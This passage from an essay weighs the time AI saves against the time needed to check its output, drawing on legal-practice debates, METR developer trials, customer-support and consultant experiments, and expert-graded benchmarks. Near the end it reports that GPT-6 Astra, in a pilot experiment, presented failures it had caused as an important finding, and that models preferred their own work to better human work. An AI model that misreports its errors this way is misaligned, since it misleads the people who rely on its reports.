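| Working time with AI | 61 minutes | 121 minutes |
| Expected loss from errors with AI | 17 minutes | 90 minutes |
| Total with AI | 78 minutes | 211 minutes |
| Total without AI | 138 minutes | 180 minutes |

Counting errors increases the generalist's loss from using AI from one minute to 31. But if the generalist made errors in 30% of tasks without AI, the total would be 247 minutes with AI and 300 without it, so using AI would be worthwhile despite the slow check. AI becomes worthwhile when the generalist's unaided error rate exceeds about 17%. A study that counts only the AI errors that remain after checking can therefore make AI look harmful to people who would have made more errors without it.

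### Why the gain need not rise with skill

In the first example, the specialist and the generalist had the same H, but specialists are usually faster at both doing the task and checking the advice. The figures below are again invented, with M = 5 and w = 0.7 for everyone.

| | By hand (H) | Check (R) | Expected time with AI | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layperson | 600 minutes | 240 minutes | 425 minutes | 175 minutes |
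| Generalist | 120 minutes | 80 minutes | 121 minutes | −1 minute |
| Specialist | 60 minutes | 20 minutes | 43 minutes | 17 minutes |
| Specialist who does this task every week | 25 minutes | 15 minutes | 27.5 minutes | −2.5 minutes |

The gain falls, rises and falls again as skill increases. Apart from the few minutes spent asking, it depends on the ratio of R, the time needed to check the answer, to H, the time needed to do the task without help. Learning a field raises the gain only while it shortens the check proportionally more than the task. A specialist who does the task every week can check an answer faster than anyone else, but can do the task almost as fast as they can check it.

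The layperson saves the most time but is also the most likely to miss errors. If each error wasted ten hours, a rise of 29 percentage points in the share of tasks ending in an error would cancel the saving of 175 minutes.

### The verification-value paradox

Law has produced the best-known argument that checking cancels the benefit of AI. Yuvaraj, in *Lawyers should keep their own counsel when it comes to using AI*, sets out its premises:

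1. AI models have no understanding of whether a statement is true, so they will sometimes get facts and cases wrong.
2. The models are opaque. A lawyer sees the question and the answer but not how the model got from one to the other.
3. Lawyers owe courts and clients honesty and must stand by everything they produce, so they have to verify the AI's output exhaustively.
4. The more lawyers trust AI, the more its mistakes cost clients, and the more important verification becomes.

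Yuvaraj concludes from these premises that a matching increase in the cost of verification will offset any gain in efficiency. The net value of AI, which he defines as the time saved minus the cost of verifying, will therefore often be negligible for research, drafting and document review. He calls this a hypothesis, and does not say that lawyers should never use AI.

The first three premises support a duty to check, which courts already enforce, but they don't support the last step. A check can become more important without taking longer, or without taking as much time as the AI saved. Under the break-even rule, the paradox requires R to grow along with wH, and the premises don't link the two.

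*GenAI, the Verification-Value Paradox*, a critique in the Canadian online legal magazine Slaw, objects that lawyers already check junior colleagues' memos and experts' reports as part of their job, and that editing a decent draft is faster than starting from nothing. It adds that firms use AI for parts of a file, so poor results in legal research don't make AI useless for other parts. It also argues that Yuvaraj overrates human accuracy and relies on dated studies of AI errors. Law Journal Newsletters (2026) similarly distinguishes between low-stakes tasks, where checking is light, and core legal work, where it is heavy.

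A hypothetical legal research memo shows how much the first objection matters. Preparing it by hand takes a lawyer seven hours, with three spent reading the cases and four spent finding them and writing. With AI, the lawyer still spends three hours reading. If the AI takes five minutes, and the lawyer accepts 70% of its memos and redoes the rest by hand, the expected time falls from 420 minutes to 311. The lawyer saves almost two hours on average despite having to read every case, because the lawyer would have read them anyway.

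A reader who replied to the critique pointed out that the lawyer must also check for cases the AI has left out. If that means repeating two of the four hours of searching and writing, the expected time rises to 431 minutes and the saving disappears. The reader also noted that traditional research methods rarely turn up invented cases.

The dispute therefore depends largely on how much of the research a lawyer must repeat before trusting that nothing important is missing. The Slaw critique objects that Yuvaraj has no time-and-motion studies (records of how long each part of the work takes), but offers none for verification either. The trial in which 59 law students wrote much faster with GPT-4 comes close to such a study, but students don't answer to a client or court.

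A better study would randomly assign real matters to lawyers with and without AI, and record the time they spend searching, drafting, checking and correcting. Specialists who didn't know which lawyers had used AI would count the errors and omissions. If checking time rose by about as much as drafting time fell, Yuvaraj would be right about that kind of task. The researchers would need to report each kind of task separately, since the paradox could hold for court briefs but not for routine letters.

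### Experienced developers in METR's trials

Unlike law, programming has a timed experiment on AI use. In METR's 2025 trial, 16 experienced open-source developers supplied 246 tasks from projects they knew well. The researchers randomly decided for each task whether the developer could use AI. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%). Dubach (2026) reports that the developers nevertheless believed AI had made them 20% faster.

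These developers resembled the specialist who does the same task every week. They knew their code well enough to work quickly without AI, and the AI's code had to meet their projects' high standards. According to *AI-driven Software Development* (2026), METR's researchers attributed the slowdown partly to the effort of reviewing and correcting the AI's suggestions.

The developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions and spent about 9% of their time on AI-assisted tasks reviewing and cleaning up its output. That is about 11% of the time the tasks would have taken without AI, and more than half as much time as the whole slowdown.

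METR (2026) began a second experiment in August 2025 with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Ten had taken part in the first experiment, and their tasks now took 18% less time with AI (confidence interval 38% less to 9% more). The new recruits' tasks took 4% less time (15% less to 9% more). Neither result rules out that AI had no effect.

METR considers these estimates unreliable and probably too low. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One developer avoided submitting tasks that would take AI two hours and him twenty. The experiment therefore missed many of the people and tasks for which AI saves the most time. METR had also cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which may have put off other developers.

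Another problem was that some developers worked on something else while an AI agent was running. In the break-even rule, M should count only the minutes when a person can't do other work. An agent that runs for an hour may need five minutes of instructions from its user, but checking its work still takes the user's full attention. As people learn to run several agents at once, R becomes a larger part of the total time they spend.

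People's own estimates are much higher. In a survey published in May, METR (2026) asked respondents how AI had changed the value of their work. Looking back, they estimated that AI had multiplied it by 1.3 in March 2025, when the first trial was running, and by 2 in March 2026. METR's staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they remembered how far the developers in the first trial had misjudged their speed. The survey results do not directly contradict those of the trials, because respondents estimated value rather than time and most had not taken part in the trials.

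### When a colleague does the checking

The break-even rule assumes that the person who uses the AI also checks its output, but in many companies one programmer produces the code and another reviews it. *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* (2026) reports that individual developers can appear faster while creating more review and maintenance work for others. In one organisation, AI-generated code grew from about four million lines a year to a projected 15 million a month, and one practitioner could not say what the extra code was worth.

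Dubach reports that teams that used AI heavily merged 98% more pull requests (proposed changes to a program), while review time rose by 91%. These figures are second-hand and don't come from an experiment, so busy teams may just have adopted more AI. Dubach also says that writing code makes up only 25% to 35% of software development. If AI halved the time spent on that part, the whole job would take about 13% to 18% less time, and additional review could use up much of the saving.

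Measures of output easily miss the time spent checking. *Vibe Coding* concludes that carefully measured gains are real but smaller than the headlines suggest, and that they come with later drawbacks the same studies don't count. An employer applying the break-even rule should therefore add up the time of everyone involved, including the colleague who approves the work.

### Who gains most

Several well-known experiments found that beginners gained most from AI. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond studied about 5,000 customer-support agents who received suggested replies from an AI. The agents resolved 15% more problems per hour on average. The less experienced agents gained about twice as much, while the most experienced became only slightly faster and the quality of their work fell a little.

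In a field experiment with several thousand software developers at three organisations, Cui and colleagues found that those using AI completed 26% more tasks, with larger gains for less experienced developers. *Agentic AI in the Software Development Lifecycle* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which developers with AI wrote a small web server in 55.8% less time than those without it.

A field experiment in Kenya found the opposite pattern. Otis and colleagues gave some of 640 small-business owners a GPT-4 adviser on WhatsApp and the others a standard business guide, and followed them for five months. On average, the adviser made no measurable difference to revenue and profit. Owners whose businesses had been doing well gained just over 15%, but those whose businesses had been doing badly lost about 8%.

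The weaker owners tended to follow generic advice, such as cutting prices or advertising more, while the stronger ones chose suggestions that suited their business. An early version of the paper put more weight on another difference, that the weaker owners had asked about harder problems.

Much of the contrast may come from how easily people could check the output. A support agent can read a suggested reply in seconds and see from the customer's response whether it solved the problem. A developer can run a set of tests on a small web server. A shopkeeper who follows advice to cut prices may wait months to find out whether that was a mistake, and even if profit falls, can't be sure why. Judging the advice beforehand takes the same business sense that separates successful owners from struggling ones.

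An experiment with 758 management consultants by Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2023) fits this explanation. On product-development tasks, GPT-4 raised weaker consultants' scores by 43% and stronger consultants' scores by 17%. The researchers designed another task so that the AI would give a plausible but wrong answer, and finding the right one required close reading of interview notes. Consultants with AI were 19 percentage points less likely to get that task right than those without it.

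But the AI was also less accurate on the second task, so we can't tell from the experiment whether the harder check or the worse advice made the difference. The comparison between Kenya and the support centre has the same problem. The support agents' AI had also learned from the company's best agents, so beginners had more to gain from it than veterans. A direct test would keep the accuracy of the advice the same and vary only how easily people could check it.

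METR's first trial shows that easy testing isn't enough to make AI advice worth having. The developers in the trial could run the AI's code, but they also had to decide whether it suited a large project with its own conventions, and they lost little by writing the code themselves. Beginners gain most when anyone can quickly check an answer that would take them a long time to produce. When judging the answer takes the same knowledge as producing it, beginners are more likely to accept bad advice, as Huang and colleagues' model of rational over-delegation predicts.

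Familiarity with AI can also change who benefits. *Agentic AI in the Software Development Lifecycle* reports that experienced users of Claude are much more successful with it than newcomers. Better instructions raise w in the break-even rule, so two equally skilled programmers can get different results from the same tool.

### How current output fares under expert grading

The share of AI work that people can accept unchanged is rising quickly but is still low for large projects. The Remote Labor Index tests AI on real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. According to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, the index's main measure is the share of projects in which human evaluators judge the AI's work at least as good as a paid professional's. Import AI (2026) reports that the best score rose from 2.5% in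 October 2025 to 16.1% in July 2026.

If w is 16.1%, using the AI on a ten-hour project saves time only if instructing it and checking its work take less than 97 minutes in total. At the 2025 score, the limit was 15 minutes. Both limits assume that a rejected project is worthless, which is often too pessimistic.

The research group Epoch AI tests models on work that its staff do, such as planning research and designing graphics, and has experts grade the results by the standard for employees. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that in the October 2026 round, the best models met 65% of the criteria on average. Epoch would have rejected or sent back every one of these pieces if an employee had submitted it.

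Some of the faults would be hard for an outsider to notice. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra capped other models' responses at so short a length that 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models, and a reader who knew little about such experiments might have accepted it.

In the November round reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), none of the six models met the employee standard on any task, although two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% of the standard, and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher. The models also preferred their own output to better work by people, so having a model review its own work would not have replaced the expert's check.

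A score of 65% doesn't mean that w is 0.65. If Epoch rejects every piece of work as submitted, w is zero, and under the simple rule AI could never save time. In practice, an expert can often repair the work instead of starting again. With a repair time of K, AI saves time when every answer needs repair if

M + R + K < H

In the two-hour example, the specialist would still save time if repairs took less than 95 minutes. For the generalist, who needs 80 minutes just to find the faults, repairs would have to take less than 35 minutes. Work that is two-thirds right can therefore be useful to a specialist but waste a generalist's time.

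Basic chart-making has already passed the threshold. Epoch removed it from the test because Claude Fable 5.1 now produces an acceptable chart on the first try most of the time, and Epoch's staff have partly automated that step in their daily work.
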